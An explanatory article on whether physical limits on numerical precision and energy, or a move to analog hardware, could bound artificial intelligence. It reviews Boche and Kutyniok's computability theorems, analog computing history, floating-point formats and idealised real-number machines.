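# Can analog computing or physical limits on energy and numerical precision bound artificial intelligence?

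## The argument and the terms it uses

Nearly every computer today is digital, which means it computes with symbols from a finite set, in practice zeros and ones. An analog computer works with continuously varying physical quantities, such as voltage, current, the intensity of light or the phase of an oscillation. Engineers built analog machines long before digital ones and largely gave them up in the second half of the twentieth century. Artificial intelligence has revived interest in them because the computation in the neural networks behind current AI systems consists mostly of multiplications and additions, which simple analog circuits can also do, and the digital chips that now do this work use a great deal of electricity.

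Some researchers and chip founders go further and argue that digital hardware puts a ceiling on what AI can become. Taken apart, the argument contains five claims:

1. Digital machines store only approximations of real numbers.
2. This bounds what they can do.
3. Their energy use is nearing a limit.
4. Analog hardware escapes both limits.
5. General AI, meaning AI able to do the cognitive work that people do, therefore waits for new hardware, or never comes.

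The list mixes questions about what a machine can compute at all, how much energy the computation uses, and how soon general AI could arrive. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, and most of the argument's defenders hold only part of it.

### Who holds which claim

The mathematical part comes from Gitta Kutyniok, a mathematician at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU), and Holger Boche, an information theorist at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). In *Reliable AI*, Bacho, Boche and Kutyniok (2023) state claim 1, that digital hardware "can only approximate real numbers" because it works with finitely many binary digits. They derive claim 2 from theorems. For certain problems with continuous inputs and outputs, such as reconstructing an image from a scanner's measurements, no digital algorithm can guarantee an answer within whatever error bound the user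 sets for every permitted input.

The theorems rule out only a guarantee. In *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022) confine their result to reconstruction problems of this kind and add that their findings "do not question the impressive power of deep learning". A machine without a guarantee can still give good answers nearly all the time, so claim 2 in this form does not by itself lead to claim 5.

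Kutyniok and Boche also hold claim 4, but with conditions that popular versions of the argument often omit. In *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022) studied the Blum-Shub-Smale machine, an idealised machine that stores real numbers exactly and performs each exact arithmetic operation in a single step. The barrier can disappear on that machine, but they point out that no such device exists, that nobody knows whether one could, and that the barrier returns if the machine's inputs are inexact.

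Kutyniok's shorter statements are looser. In MCQST's *Gitta Kutyniok*, her profile page at the Munich Center for Quantum Science and Technology, she describes quantum computing as one possible realisation of the Blum-Shub-Smale model, although Bacho and colleagues had found that some of the digital limits persist in the standard models of a quantum computer. The profile also includes the energy half of claim 4, as something analog computing "might" resolve. Speaking to Computer Vision News (2023), she proposed augmenting digital hardware with analog hardware, which is much milder than replacing it. MCML's *Gitta Kutyniok Featured in Heise on Energy-Efficient AI* (2026) reports that she discussed neuromorphic chips, whose design is inspired by the nervous system, as a way to cut AI's energy consumption.

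The most prominent defender of claims 3 to 5 is Naveen Rao, co-founder and chief executive of Unconventional AI, a start-up that designs analog chips for AI. He previously founded Nervana, which Intel bought, and Mosaic, which the software company Databricks bought. In *The 80-Year Bet*, an interview from December 2025, Rao and Bornstein (2025) discuss why digital computing, after eighty years of development, may be the wrong substrate for AI. They compare the brain, which runs on 20 watts, with data centres, which use 4% of the power on the US grid.

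On general AI, Rao thinks that digital simulation loses time and causality. In a physical circuit, each state causes the next in real time, while in a digital simulation a program calculates numbers that represent those states, at whatever speed the processor allows. This is a real difference in how the machine reaches its result, but it would matter for general AI only if some cognitive task depended on it, which would have to be shown. A16z, the venture capital firm that produced the interview, lists about four minutes for the question "Does this get us closer to AGI?" in its running order.

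Rao's investors hold a weaker version of claim 5 than the one in the list. In *Investing in Unconventional*, Bornstein, Appenzeller and Raghuram (2025) expect digital systems to keep scaling "for the foreseeable future" and allow that graphics processors, the digital chips on which most AI runs, have arguably achieved machine intelligence already. They think new hardware matters because it could make intelligence cheap enough to be everywhere, with a theoretical saving of roughly a thousandfold. Others hold the strong version, such as the computer scientist Tim Dettmers, who argues from hardware limits that general AI will not happen.

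The commercial interests here are large and mostly disclosed. Rao, a founder of Unconventional AI, sells the remedy his argument recommends. His interviewer, Matt Bornstein, is one of his backers. Bornstein co-wrote the investment post, published the same day as the interview, which announced that a16z was co-leading a $475 million seed round in the company. These interests don't make the claims false, but the figures in the interview need support from someone with less at stake.

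Kutyniok and Boche both appear to have a research interest in alternatives to digital chips. The funding note in Boche and colleagues' 2022 paper on deep learning lists public money, including a German ministry's grant to Boche for a project on neuromorphic hardware. LMU's *Researchers are working on more sustainable and reliable AI from Germany* describes a joint programme of LMU, TUM and TU Dresden on neuromorphic, quantum and biological computing. Funding notes do not record shareholdings, so this one cannot settle whether either professor also has a commercial interest. Neither kind of interest would affect whether their theorems are correct, because that depends on the proofs.

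### Analog and digital machines

In the late nineteenth century, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, built an analog computer to calculate the height of tides. Mathematicians could write the height as a long trigonometric expression, but working it out by hand was slow and prone to error. Thomson arranged shafts, cranks and pulleys so that turning the machine produced the value of the expression. The builder of an analog computer sets up a physical system that obeys the same equations as the thing under study, then lets it run. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Analog Computing?* traces this principle back to the Antikythera mechanism, a set of gears that ancient Greeks used to predict eclipses.

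The high point came in 1931, when Vannevar Bush at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the differential analyzer, a roomful of gears and shafts driven by electric motors. It could solve a wide variety of differential equations, which describe how physical quantities change, but an operator had to reconfigure the machine by hand for each new equation.

Digital computers of the late 1930s were clumsy, expensive and worse at the job, and they were slow to replace analog machines. Dag Spicer, a curator at the Computer History Museum, told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that analog machines had their heyday from about 1935 to 1980, and that engineers used them to design jet aircraft and model the North American electrical grid. But a digital machine needed only a new program where the analyzer needed new gearing, and this advantage mattered more and more once transistors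 became cheap and small.

Precision also favored digital machines. To make an analog device more precise, a manufacturer has to make its parts more accurately, and the computer scientist Bruce MacLennan told Communications of the ACM that this becomes difficult and expensive. A digital designer can instead add bits, each of which doubles the number of levels the machine can distinguish without requiring better-made parts.

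Both advantages depend on error correction. A digital circuit is physically an analog one, with voltages that drift and jitter, but its designers set thresholds that determine which voltages count as ones and which as zeros. Suppose that 1 volt stands for a one and 0 volts for a zero, with the threshold halfway. A signal that arrives at 0.9 volts still counts as a one, and the next gate outputs 1 volt, which removes the error. In an analog circuit, 0.9 volts represents a different number from 1 volt. The missing tenth could be noise or part of the answer, and later stages cannot distinguish the two, so errors from successive stages can accumulate. Digital machines get this protection by rounding every quantity to one of a finite set of values, which is the drawback described in claim 1.

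Analog circuits can still do simple arithmetic with far fewer parts than digital ones. The current through a resistor is the voltage multiplied by the conductance (the inverse of the resistance), so a single component performs a multiplication. If 0.2 volts across one resistor gives 0.6 milliamps and 0.5 volts across another gives 1 milliamp, a wire that joins them carries 1.6 milliamps, so the addition needs no further parts. A digital multiplier needs hundreds of transistors for one such product. Analog hardware is attractive for neural networks because they repeat these two operations an enormous number of times, and the conductances can represent a network's weights, the adjustable numbers it has learned. MacLennan likewise considers analog hardware suited to work with a narrow range of computations, such as neural networks, because it is harder to program for anything else.

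### How a digital machine stores a number

AI chips store most numbers in a floating-point format, which uses a fixed number of bits for each. One bit gives the sign, some give a power of two that sets the number's rough size, and the rest give the binary digits after the point, which determine how finely the format can distinguish neighbouring values.

The square root of 2 is a convenient test because it is irrational, meaning that it is not a ratio of two integers and its digits never end or settle into a repeating pattern. In binary it begins 1.0110101000001. BF16 stores seven digits after the point, so the number is rounded to 1.0110101, which is 1.4140625 in decimal. FP4, in its usual layout, stores one digit after the point, so the number is rounded to 1.5, which is closer than the other option, 1.

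| Format | Bits | Stored value for the square root of 2 | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 4 | 1.5 | 6.1% |
| FP8 (with three digits after the point) | 8 | 1.375 | 2.8% |
| BF16 | 16 | 1.4140625 | 0.011% |
| FP32 | 32 | 1.4142135 (to seven decimal places) | 0.0000017% |

So claim 1 is true of every such format, but the limitation also affects some rational numbers. Boche and colleagues note that floating-point arithmetic stores 1/3 only approximately, because 1/3 has an endless expansion in binary too.

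A digital machine can also approximate the square root of 2 more closely than a fixed format allows. Mathematicians call a number t computable if some program, given any whole number n, returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of t. For n = 10 the program has to come within 1/1024, which the BF16 value, 181/128, already does. For n = 100 the same finite program has to run longer and use more memory. Engineers choose the precision of a fixed format. Most real numbers are not computable, since there are only countably many programs, but the square root of 2 and π are. Any support for claim 2 therefore has to come from operations on numbers, where a program may be unable to tell how close it is to the right result.

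### Operations, energy and power

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. When a network multiplies a list of 1,000 inputs by a 1,000 × 1,000 table of weights, it performs about a million multiplications and nearly as many additions, for a total of about 2 million FLOP.

The joule is the unit of energy. The watt is the unit of power, the rate at which a device uses energy, and equals one joule per second. A chip that draws 1,000 watts and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP each second uses a trillionth of a joule per FLOP. In 2024 Quanta Magazine cited news reports of a planned data centre for Microsoft and OpenAI that would draw about 5 gigawatts, or 5 billion joules per second.

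Claim 3 can refer to joules or watts, and its defenders do not always specify which. A limit in joules would be a minimum energy per operation, set by either physics or transistor technology. A limit in watts would come from a shortage of power stations, grid connections or money. Total power can rise even as the energy per operation falls. If chips become twice as efficient but companies run four times as many operations per second, total power doubles.

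Rounding tends to harm training a model more than running it, which engineers call inference. In training, a program repeatedly compares the network's outputs with examples, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. In inference, the weights stay fixed and the network only computes outputs from new inputs. If a weight is 1.5 in FP4 and the training program adds 0.01, the sum rounds back to 1.5 and the adjustment is lost, unless the program keeps a more precise copy of the weight. A chip that runs a finished model well, whether analog or digital, may therefore be unable to train one.

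### What kind of evidence bears on each claim

Counting the values available in a digital format is enough to show that it only approximates the real numbers. Proofs can partly settle whether this approximation limits what machines can do, depending on which problems a theorem covers and what it assumes about the inputs. For AI as people use it, training experiments are more direct, because researchers can reduce the number of bits and measure how much worse the networks perform. If precision were the bottleneck, performance should drop noticeably long before precision is reduced to four bits.

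Evaluating the claim about energy requires thermodynamics, which sets a minimum energy for certain operations, and measurements of how far current chips exceed that minimum. If the claim is about power instead, measured in watts, then records of electricity use and chip efficiency over time are relevant.

Analog hardware is said to escape the limits of computability and to use less energy than digital hardware. The first claim is again a question for proof, here about machines with noisy signals, since all physical signals carry noise. The second is an empirical question. Theory can be used to calculate how much energy a more precise signal needs, and the brain is evidence that some kind of low-power computation is possible, but testing the claim requires measurements of working chips, including Unconventional AI's prototype. Those measurements must include the whole system's energy use and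 compare it with that of a good digital system on the same task.

The claim about general AI is a forecast, so no proof or single measurement can settle it. One can judge it by its assumptions about hardware and by whether digital systems keep improving. It also does not follow from the other four claims. Even if analog chips turned out to be a thousand times cheaper to run, digital machines might still reach general AI first, at a higher price. To show that an energy limit would delay general AI, one has to show that digital machines would hit the limit before reaching general AI, which requires an estimate of how much computation general AI needs.

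## Proofs about what digital machines cannot compute over the real numbers

The theorems behind claim 2 concern the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer. It has unlimited time and memory and never makes an error, so no physical digital computer can do a task that no Turing machine can do. The theorems show that for some tasks no approximation of a real-valued input is close enough to guarantee a good answer.

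### Irrational numbers are within reach

The square root of 2 is computable because a program can get within 2⁻ⁿ of it for any whole number n. The program starts with the interval from 1 to 2 and halves it n times, each time keeping the half that contains the root. The first midpoint is 1.5, whose square, 2.25, is more than 2, so the root lies in the lower half. The next midpoint is 1.25, whose square, 1.5625, is less than 2, so the root lies between 1.25 and 1.5. After n steps the interval is 2⁻ⁿ wide, so either end is within 2⁻ⁿ of the root. Each step compares two fractions, which a digital machine can do exactly.

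A program can approximate π by adding the terms of the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + …. The running totals fall alternately above and below π, so the error is always smaller than the next term. After 2,048 terms, the next term is 4/4097, so the total is within 1/1024 of π. Other series reach this accuracy much faster.

So a number can be irrational and still be computable. Turing machines can also do ordinary calculations with computable numbers. Boche and colleagues list addition, multiplication, square roots, exponentials and logarithms among the operations that these machines can carry out on such numbers to any accuracy.

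Comparing two numbers is harder. If they differ, a program can calculate both more and more precisely until the approximations show which is larger. If they are equal, the program never reaches a point where it can stop. No program can decide for every pair of computable numbers whether they are equal, and the theorems build on this result.

### Why a jump is a problem

The usual definition of computability for functions goes back to Alan Turing and is called Borel-Turing computability. A function is computable in this sense if a single program can take any permitted input and any error bound, read the input as precisely as it needs, and return the function's value to within that bound. For instance, to square a number between 0 and 10 with an error of at most 0.01, the program can read the number to within 0.0004, because an input error of that size changes the square by at most about 0.008.

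A function that jumps fails this test. Suppose a function equals 0 for negative t and 1 for all other t, and that t is exactly 0. The program can determine that t is within 10⁻¹⁰ of 0, or within 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but both ranges include numbers on either side of the jump. It has to answer after finitely many requests, and it would give the same answer for some negative numbers and some positive ones. The correct values for those numbers are 0 and 1, so the smallest possible worst-case error is 0.5, which the program achieves by answering 0.5.

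An optimisation problem with two unknowns has the same difficulty. The task is to minimise |x₁| + |x₂| subject to x₁ + (1 + t)x₂ = 1, where t is a given number near 0. One can think of x₁ and x₂ as grams of two ingredients that together must supply one unit of a nutrient. Each gram of the first supplies 1 unit and each gram of the second supplies 1 + t units, so the solution with the smallest total weight uses only the stronger ingredient.

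| t | Minimiser (x₁, x₂) | Minimum value |
|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0 | any mix (s, 1 − s) with s from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | (0, 0.999) | 0.999 |

The minimiser is (1, 0) for t just below 0 and (0, 1/(1 + t)) for t above 0, so it jumps by about 1.41 as t crosses 0. A program that has read finitely many digits of t and found only zeros cannot determine which side of 0 t is on. The best it can output is (½, ½), which is about 0.71 from either candidate, so no program can guarantee a smaller error for every t.

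The minimum value has no such jump. It is 1 for t below 0 and 1/(1 + t) above, and the two pieces meet at t = 0, so a small error in t causes only a small error in the value. A digital machine can therefore compute the minimum value to any accuracy, but it can't always get close to a solution that achieves it.

### The weakest definition of computing

Boche and colleagues used Banach-Mazur computability, the weakest definition in common use, to show that a more generous definition of computing would not make the minimiser computable. A sequence of numbers is computable if one program, given k and n, returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the k-th number. A function is Banach-Mazur computable if it turns every computable sequence of inputs into a computable sequence of outputs. Every function that is computable in Turing's sense is also Banach-Mazur computable, so a function that is not Banach-Mazur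 computable is not computable in any of the usual senses.

The two-variable problem fails it. The proof starts from a list of all computer programs. Let tₖ be 2⁻ʲ if the k-th program halts at step j, and 0 if it never halts. This sequence is computable because running the k-th program for n steps is enough to find tₖ to within 2⁻ⁿ. If the program halts at step j within those n steps, tₖ is 2⁻ʲ, and if it does not, 0 is close enough.

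Take any rule that picks a minimiser for each t, and suppose that at t = 0 it picks a mix with x₁ at least ½. If the k-th program runs for ever, tₖ = 0 and x₁ is at least ½, but if it halts, tₖ is positive and x₁ must be 0. A program that could calculate x₁ to within 0.1 for every k could therefore determine which programs halt, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in all cases. If the rule picks a mix with x₁ below ½ at t = 0, the same argument works with −2⁻ʲ in place of 2⁻ʲ.

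### Reconstructing images from measurements

A scanner's measurements y are related to the unknown image x by y = Ax + e, where the matrix A describes how the scanner turns an image into measurements and e is noise. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), for example, A encodes a Fourier transform. Recovering x from y is called an inverse problem. There are usually fewer measurements than pixels, so many images fit the same data and the software needs a rule for choosing among them.

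One such rule, basis pursuit, selects the image with the smallest sum of absolute pixel values among all those whose predicted measurements lie within a distance ε of y. That image tends to have few non-zero pixels. The two-variable problem is basis pursuit with one measurement, two pixels and ε = 0. A related rule, the lasso, minimises a weighted total of the sum of absolute pixel values and the mismatch with the measurements.

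Boche and colleagues proved that for any fixed ε between 0 and ¼, no Banach-Mazur computable function stays within ¼ of the basis-pursuit image for every A and y of a given size. For the lasso with a rational weight below 5/4, no such function stays within 1/8. Both results hold even if A and y are bounded, so the failures don't depend on enormous inputs. The proof encodes the halting problem in two sequences of problems that approach the same tie from different sides, as in the small example.

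Boche and colleagues describe a set of inputs on which every Banach-Mazur computable function has a worst-case error of at least 1/10, even though the standard condition numbers are all at most 1, which is very good. Bad conditioning, meaning that a tiny change in the input causes a large change in the output, is what numerical analysts usually suspect when a calculation goes wrong, but it can't explain this error. The condition number of the solution map is small despite the jump in the problem because it compares the nearest members of two sets of solutions. At t = 0, every mix between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a solution, so whichever way t moves, the new solution is close to one of the old ones.

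The programs used in practice start from a rough image and improve it step by step. For some of them, the images provably converge to the right one, but the theorem implies that no general rule can determine when a program has come within a required distance of it. The programs therefore stop by rules of thumb, which according to Boche and colleagues typically give acceptable results.

The theorem also concerns a single algorithm that must work for every A of a given size. A particular scanner has a fixed A, and the theorem does not rule out a reliable algorithm designed for that A. Boche and colleagues describe the general task as much harder than the task for a fixed A.

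### Other optimisation problems

*Computability of Optimizers* (Lee, Boche and Kutyniok, 2023) examines how far these limits extend beyond imaging. Its main theorem is roughly that if the minimiser jumps by a distance κ as the input moves along a computable path, no program can guarantee an error below κ/2. For the two-variable problem, κ is about 1.41, which gives the 0.71 found above.

Lee and colleagues apply the theorem to investment portfolios, communication channels and linear programs, in which one maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. For linear programs with real coefficients, no algorithm is guaranteed to come closer than ½ to an optimal solution in every case. Yet linear programming is among the most successful uses of digital computers. They point out that most known algorithms for it assume integer coefficients, and that an algorithm with a guaranteed polynomial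 running time has existed for that case since 1979. In several of their examples, a program can also compute the optimal value, though not a solution that attains it.

One example is a neural network with three inputs and three hidden units, each of which outputs 0 if its total input is negative and the total itself otherwise. Given at least 14 training examples with real-valued entries, no algorithm can find the weights with the lowest training error for every data set, or even guarantee to come within a distance of less than 4 of them. But this result is about the weights, which can change a great deal without changing any of the network's outputs, for example when two hidden units are swapped together with their weights. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem leaves open whether an algorithm can approximate the function the network computes, which is what users normally care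 about. They expect similar results for larger networks but have not proved them.

### Networks that exist but cannot be trained

The work on inverse problems took some of its ideas from *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* by Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2022). They studied whether an algorithm could use training data to produce good reconstruction networks for problems where such networks provably exist. According to Boche and colleagues, for some classes of problems no algorithm can, even if it may make random choices and request its data to any accuracy. For every whole number K above 2, there is a class of well-conditioned inputs on which every trained network gets at most K − 1 digits right.

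This result comes closer to AI practice than the others because it concerns training. The obstacle is finding the network's weights. Once they are known, a digital machine can run the network to any accuracy, since running it takes only additions, multiplications and a simple function at each unit. How much the obstacle matters depends on K, because limiting a network to two correct digits is a nuisance but limiting it to a hundred is not. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction*, a 2020 paper on medical imaging, concluded from related work by the same three mathematicians that reconstruction networks "can and cannot be computed under different conditions".

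*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves a similar result for classification, where a network sorts inputs into categories. For many simple classification problems, training a network whose architecture is fixed in advance produces one that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist. A tiny change to the input can make an unstable network give a wrong answer. This theorem depends on fixing the architecture, which is the designer's choice and not a property of digital hardware.

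*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on learning that does not depend on any particular application. The proof assumes that the training data come from a network with computable weights, so a correct solution exists. For every learning algorithm and every fixed number of examples, there is some such network that the algorithm fails to recover, whichever examples it receives. The algorithm finds neither the original weights nor any other weights for the same architecture that compute exactly the same function.

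The barrier comes from requiring an exact copy. The same paper proves that if a small error is acceptable, some learning algorithm always fits the training data to within that error. If the size of the weights is also limited, the guarantee extends to new inputs close enough to the training examples, and a sufficiently fine grid of examples can cover the whole range of inputs. The algorithm in the proof has no direct practical use, because it searches through an endless list of candidate networks, which would take far too long.

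### Classification, and the effect of rounding the inputs

Boche and colleagues show that no program can classify every real-valued input correctly whenever two categories come arbitrarily close to each other. If there is a gap between the categories, a program may be able to do so. For example, it can separate the numbers between 0 and 1 from those between 2 and 3 by checking whether the input is below 1.5.

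It follows that the question "is this temperature above 20 degrees?" is not computable when the temperature can be any real number. Digital thermostats still work. A program can read the temperature to ten decimal places, answer correctly whenever the reading is clearly above or below 20, and otherwise report that the temperature is too close to 20 to decide.

Boche and colleagues also proved that when a program approximates a non-computable function, in general no second program can flag exactly the inputs on which the first one is wrong. They connect this result with a question that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel have raised, whether AI systems can recognise when to ask a human for help. The theorem rules out a perfect warning system in these settings, but it still allows a cautious thermostat that sometimes reports a close call when its answer would have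 been right.

The same paper contains the result that matters most for claim 2. Quantization means storing or computing a network's numbers with fewer bits. In the simplest version, which Boche and colleagues studied, every input and weight has to be one of a set of evenly spaced values, so the whole problem reduces to arithmetic with integers. Digital machines do that arithmetic exactly, and most of the barriers then fall or become much lower:

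- If the inputs are integers within a bounded range, every classification problem is computable.
- A learning algorithm exists that reproduces the outputs of any integer-weight network exactly on its training data.
- For every such network there is also a set of training examples from which an algorithm can recover the network's function on all integer inputs.

The first of these holds because a program could in principle contain a table listing the right category for every possible input. A greyscale image with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness, for example, has 256 to the power of 1,000,000 possible versions, which is a finite number. No one could build that table, and the positive theorems are in this respect as far from engineering as the negative ones, since they don't address how much time or memory a calculation needs. But claim 2 in its mathematical form is about what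 is possible with unlimited time and memory, and in that form the limit on classification disappears when the number of possible inputs is finite.

If a continuous problem is not computable, no program can check for every input whether a rounded version of the problem gives nearly the same answer as the original. Boche and colleagues therefore caution against treating the rounded problem as a faithful copy. This caution does not apply to problems that were discrete to begin with.

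### From the theorems to AI

The title of Colbrook, Antun and Hansen's paper also mentions "Smale's 18th problem", one of the open problems that the mathematician Stephen Smale listed for the twenty-first century. *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (2019) quotes the problem as "What are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human?" Colbrook, Antun and Hansen's theorems are much narrower than this question, and there are several gaps between them and a limit on AI in general.

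These proofs are worst-case results, so a single bad input is enough to break a guarantee. In the two-variable problem, the bad inputs are extremely close to t = 0. A program that reads t to 20 decimal places goes wrong only if t is within about 10⁻²⁰ of 0. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the chance of that is about 1 in 10²⁰. This estimate does not apply to every case, because an adversary could choose such a t on purpose and some real problems may have ties built into them. Boche and colleagues also object that a user cannot tell from an average error rate whether the result for a particular input is correct. That matters for a patient in a scanner, but it does not show that a system with a tiny error rate is less capable.

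Another gap is between exact and near-minimal solutions. In the two-variable problem, a program that cannot determine the sign of t can answer (1, 0), which satisfies the constraint for every t. For small positive t, such as 10⁻²⁰, the total for this answer exceeds the minimum by less than t. Someone who wants a cheap mixture has no reason to look for the true minimiser. Training a neural network is mostly like this. Engineers stop adjusting the weights when the network performs well enough, even if other weights would give a lower error.

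In image reconstruction, the location of the solution can matter a great deal, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) are different pictures and only one may show a tumour. But near a tie, if engineers know the scanner's properties to six digits and t is too small to show up in those digits, the data do not determine which picture is right, and even a machine with perfect arithmetic could not resolve the ambiguity. This agrees with the finding that the barrier applies even to a Blum-Shub-Smale machine when its inputs are inexact.

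Many important AI tasks also fall outside the theorems because they are discrete. In the paper on inverse problems, Boche and colleagues remark that the most striking progress seemed to come on discrete problems such as chess and Go. Language models also work with discrete inputs. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and it can read only a limited number of them at once. It therefore has finitely many possible inputs, and every function from those inputs to answers of limited length is computable. Whether training will find a good function is an open question in each case, but no theorem about jumps over the real numbers can show that a digital machine cannot compute one.

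*Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2024) argues that some uses of AI need guarantees, not just good average performance. According to the paper, lawmakers want AI systems to be transparent, so that the people affected can see which factors determined a decision. It cites the European AI Act as the leading example. The paper defines a digital algorithm as transparent if its result depends only on the input itself and not on which approximations of the input the machine received. An algorithm that solves a problem correctly and is transparent in this sense exists if and only if the problem is computable in Turing's sense.

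The two-variable problem illustrates their concern. Suppose t is exactly 0 and two machines receive it as a series of increasingly accurate approximations, one from below and one from above. If each machine stops as soon as t appears to be on one side of 0, the first will choose (1, 0) and the second (0, 1), or something very close to it. The machines give different answers for the same input because of how t was approximated, which has nothing to do with the problem. This would be hard to defend if the decision concerned a medical diagnosis or a braking car.

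This is a good argument for caution in safety-critical systems, but its legal part is weaker than its mathematical part. Boche and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted technical standard for transparency, so the step from the law to Turing computability is their own proposal. Their condition is only a minimum requirement, because a network can meet it and still be impossible to interpret. In practice, two machines would normally receive the same file with the same rounded numbers, and a deterministic program would give the same answer on both.

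They also concede most of what a critic of claim 2 would want. They think AI systems that do better than people on average, such as self-driving cars that have fewer accidents, could spread without such guarantees, although disputes over liability might prevent it. They add that human intelligence, if regarded as an algorithm, probably does not meet the standard either, because people have cognitive biases. If so, an AI system would not have to meet the standard to match human intelligence.

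## Proofs about analog machines, with and without noise

The mathematical half of claim 4, that analog hardware escapes the limits of digital machines, relies on proofs about idealised machines that hold every real number exactly. Such a machine would be more powerful than a Turing machine, but its extra power comes from having infinitely many digits available, and even a little noise removes that power.

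### What exact real arithmetic can do

Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale proposed the Blum-Shub-Smale machine in 1989. It adds and multiplies real numbers exactly, and it can test in a single step whether one is smaller than, equal to or larger than another. A program is a finite flowchart of such steps and must stop after finitely many of them. If the machine's memory can hold only zeros and ones, it becomes an ordinary Turing machine.

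A digital program fails on the two-variable problem because it cannot determine whether t is exactly 0. The Blum-Shub-Smale machine can compare t with 0 exactly in one step, so it picks the right minimiser.

Boche and colleagues prove that the same advantage extends to image reconstruction. When images and measurements consist of real numbers, one program on this machine solves basis pursuit exactly for every matrix A of a given size, every measurement y and every positive ε. Another does the same for the lasso. They prove this by turning both tasks into minimising a polynomial. The distance between Ax and y, where x is the image, contains a square root, so the program compares squares instead. To remove the absolute values, it writes each pixel as the difference of two non-negative numbers and minimises their sum, so that a pixel of −3 becomes 0 − 3.

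An algorithm that goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski decides whether any real numbers satisfy a given list of polynomial conditions. For example, some real x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0 exactly when b² − 4c is at least 0, so the machine only has to calculate b² − 4c and compare it with 0. A digital machine that reads b and c digit by digit can never determine whether such an x exists if b² equals 4c.

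The positive result shows what is possible in principle, but the algorithm is very slow. Boche and colleagues' bound on its running time grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. For a ten-pixel image, one factor in that bound is 21⁴¹, or about 10⁵⁴ operations.

The theorems also don't carry over directly to complex numbers, which MRI uses. The absolute value of a complex number is a square root, and the machine cannot calculate square roots exactly by adding, multiplying and comparing. It can store the square root of 2 if someone supplies it, but in finitely many steps it can only approximate that number from 2, as a digital machine can. Boche and colleagues therefore change the problem. One version replaces the absolute value with the sum of the sizes of the real and imaginary parts, which for 3 + 4i gives 7 instead of 5. They show that the digital barrier remains for this version.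 Another version replaces the sum of absolute values with a polynomial close to it, but they have no bound on how far the resulting image may be from the one basis pursuit would choose.

No such machine exists, and Boche and colleagues consider the model unsuitable for judging current analog hardware. They use it to find out which problems would remain hard even on perfect hardware. They therefore object to testing it with inexact inputs, which bring the barrier back, because such inputs remove the machine's main strength. That objection is fair for the model, but a real chip's inputs are inexact because they come from noisy sensors and circuits.

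Quantum computers do not fill the gap. Bacho and colleagues explain that a Turing machine can simulate the standard quantum models, given enough time and memory. Simulating 50 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, requires tracking 2⁵⁰ values, or about 10¹⁵, which is a very large but finite number. Quantum computers can be much faster on some tasks, such as factoring large numbers, but a quantum Turing machine computes exactly the same functions as an ordinary one. Bacho and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the next generation of AI needs quantum computing "in both digital and analog forms". Their evidence for the analog part is a set of positive results about the Blum-Shub-Smale machine, and they call those results "entirely theoretical".

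### Why exact arithmetic proves too much

Computer scientists have another reason to distrust machines that calculate with unlimited precision in single steps. In *On the Power of Random Access Machines* (1979), Arnold Schönhage showed that such a machine can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time if it is also given one more operation, division with rounding down to a whole number. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Many NP-complete problems involve scheduling or packing, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves any of them in polynomial time on an ordinary computer.

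One NP-complete problem asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Suppose the list is 3, 5, 7 and the target is 8. The machine multiplies (1 + 10³)(1 + 10⁵)(1 + 10⁷) and gets 1,001,010,110,101,001. Multiplying out the brackets means choosing either 1 or the power of ten from each, so every selection from the list contributes a 1 at the position given by its sum. The machine divides by 10⁸, rounds down to 10,010,101 and reads the last digit, which is 1 because exactly one selection, 3 + 5, adds up to 8.

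With a hundred numbers of a hundred binary digits each, there are about 10³⁰ selections to check. The machine uses a base larger than ten, so that no digit overflows, and builds the huge powers by repeated squaring, which takes roughly 20,000 multiplications. But the product has about 10³⁴ binary digits, and the model counts each multiplication as a single step even though it does an astronomical amount of work. *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (Scott Aaronson, 2005) discusses this result among other proposals for solving such problems by physical means. This one fails because it requires unlimited precision.

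The machine that Boche and colleagues define has no rounding operation, although Bacho and colleagues list rounding and truncation among its abilities. It can still find the whole part of a number by comparisons, but it needs about one comparison per binary digit, or 10³⁴ steps here. So the absurd result does not apply to their version. The result does show how quickly a model becomes physically unrealistic when it ignores the resources that endless digits would require.

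### An answer table inside one weight

Neural networks with exact real weights can also compute functions that no Turing machine can. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back into their inputs and so can run for as many steps as a task needs. In the version they analysed most, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 0 if the total is negative, 1 if it is above 1, and the total otherwise.

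*On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992) proves that such a network with rational weights can do everything a Turing machine can, and puts the size of a universal network at about 1,000 units. The network has a fixed number of units but needs unlimited memory, so it stores a whole string of bits in the output of one unit. A common encoding uses base 4, with the digit 3 for a one and the digit 1 for a zero. The string 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. To read the first bit, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts 2, which gives 1.4375, and the unit cuts this off at 1. To delete the bit, it multiplies by 4 and subtracts 3, which leaves 0.13 in base 4, the code for 01. Each additional bit requires the output to be four times as precise, so even this network needs unlimited precision in its outputs, although its weights are simple fractions.

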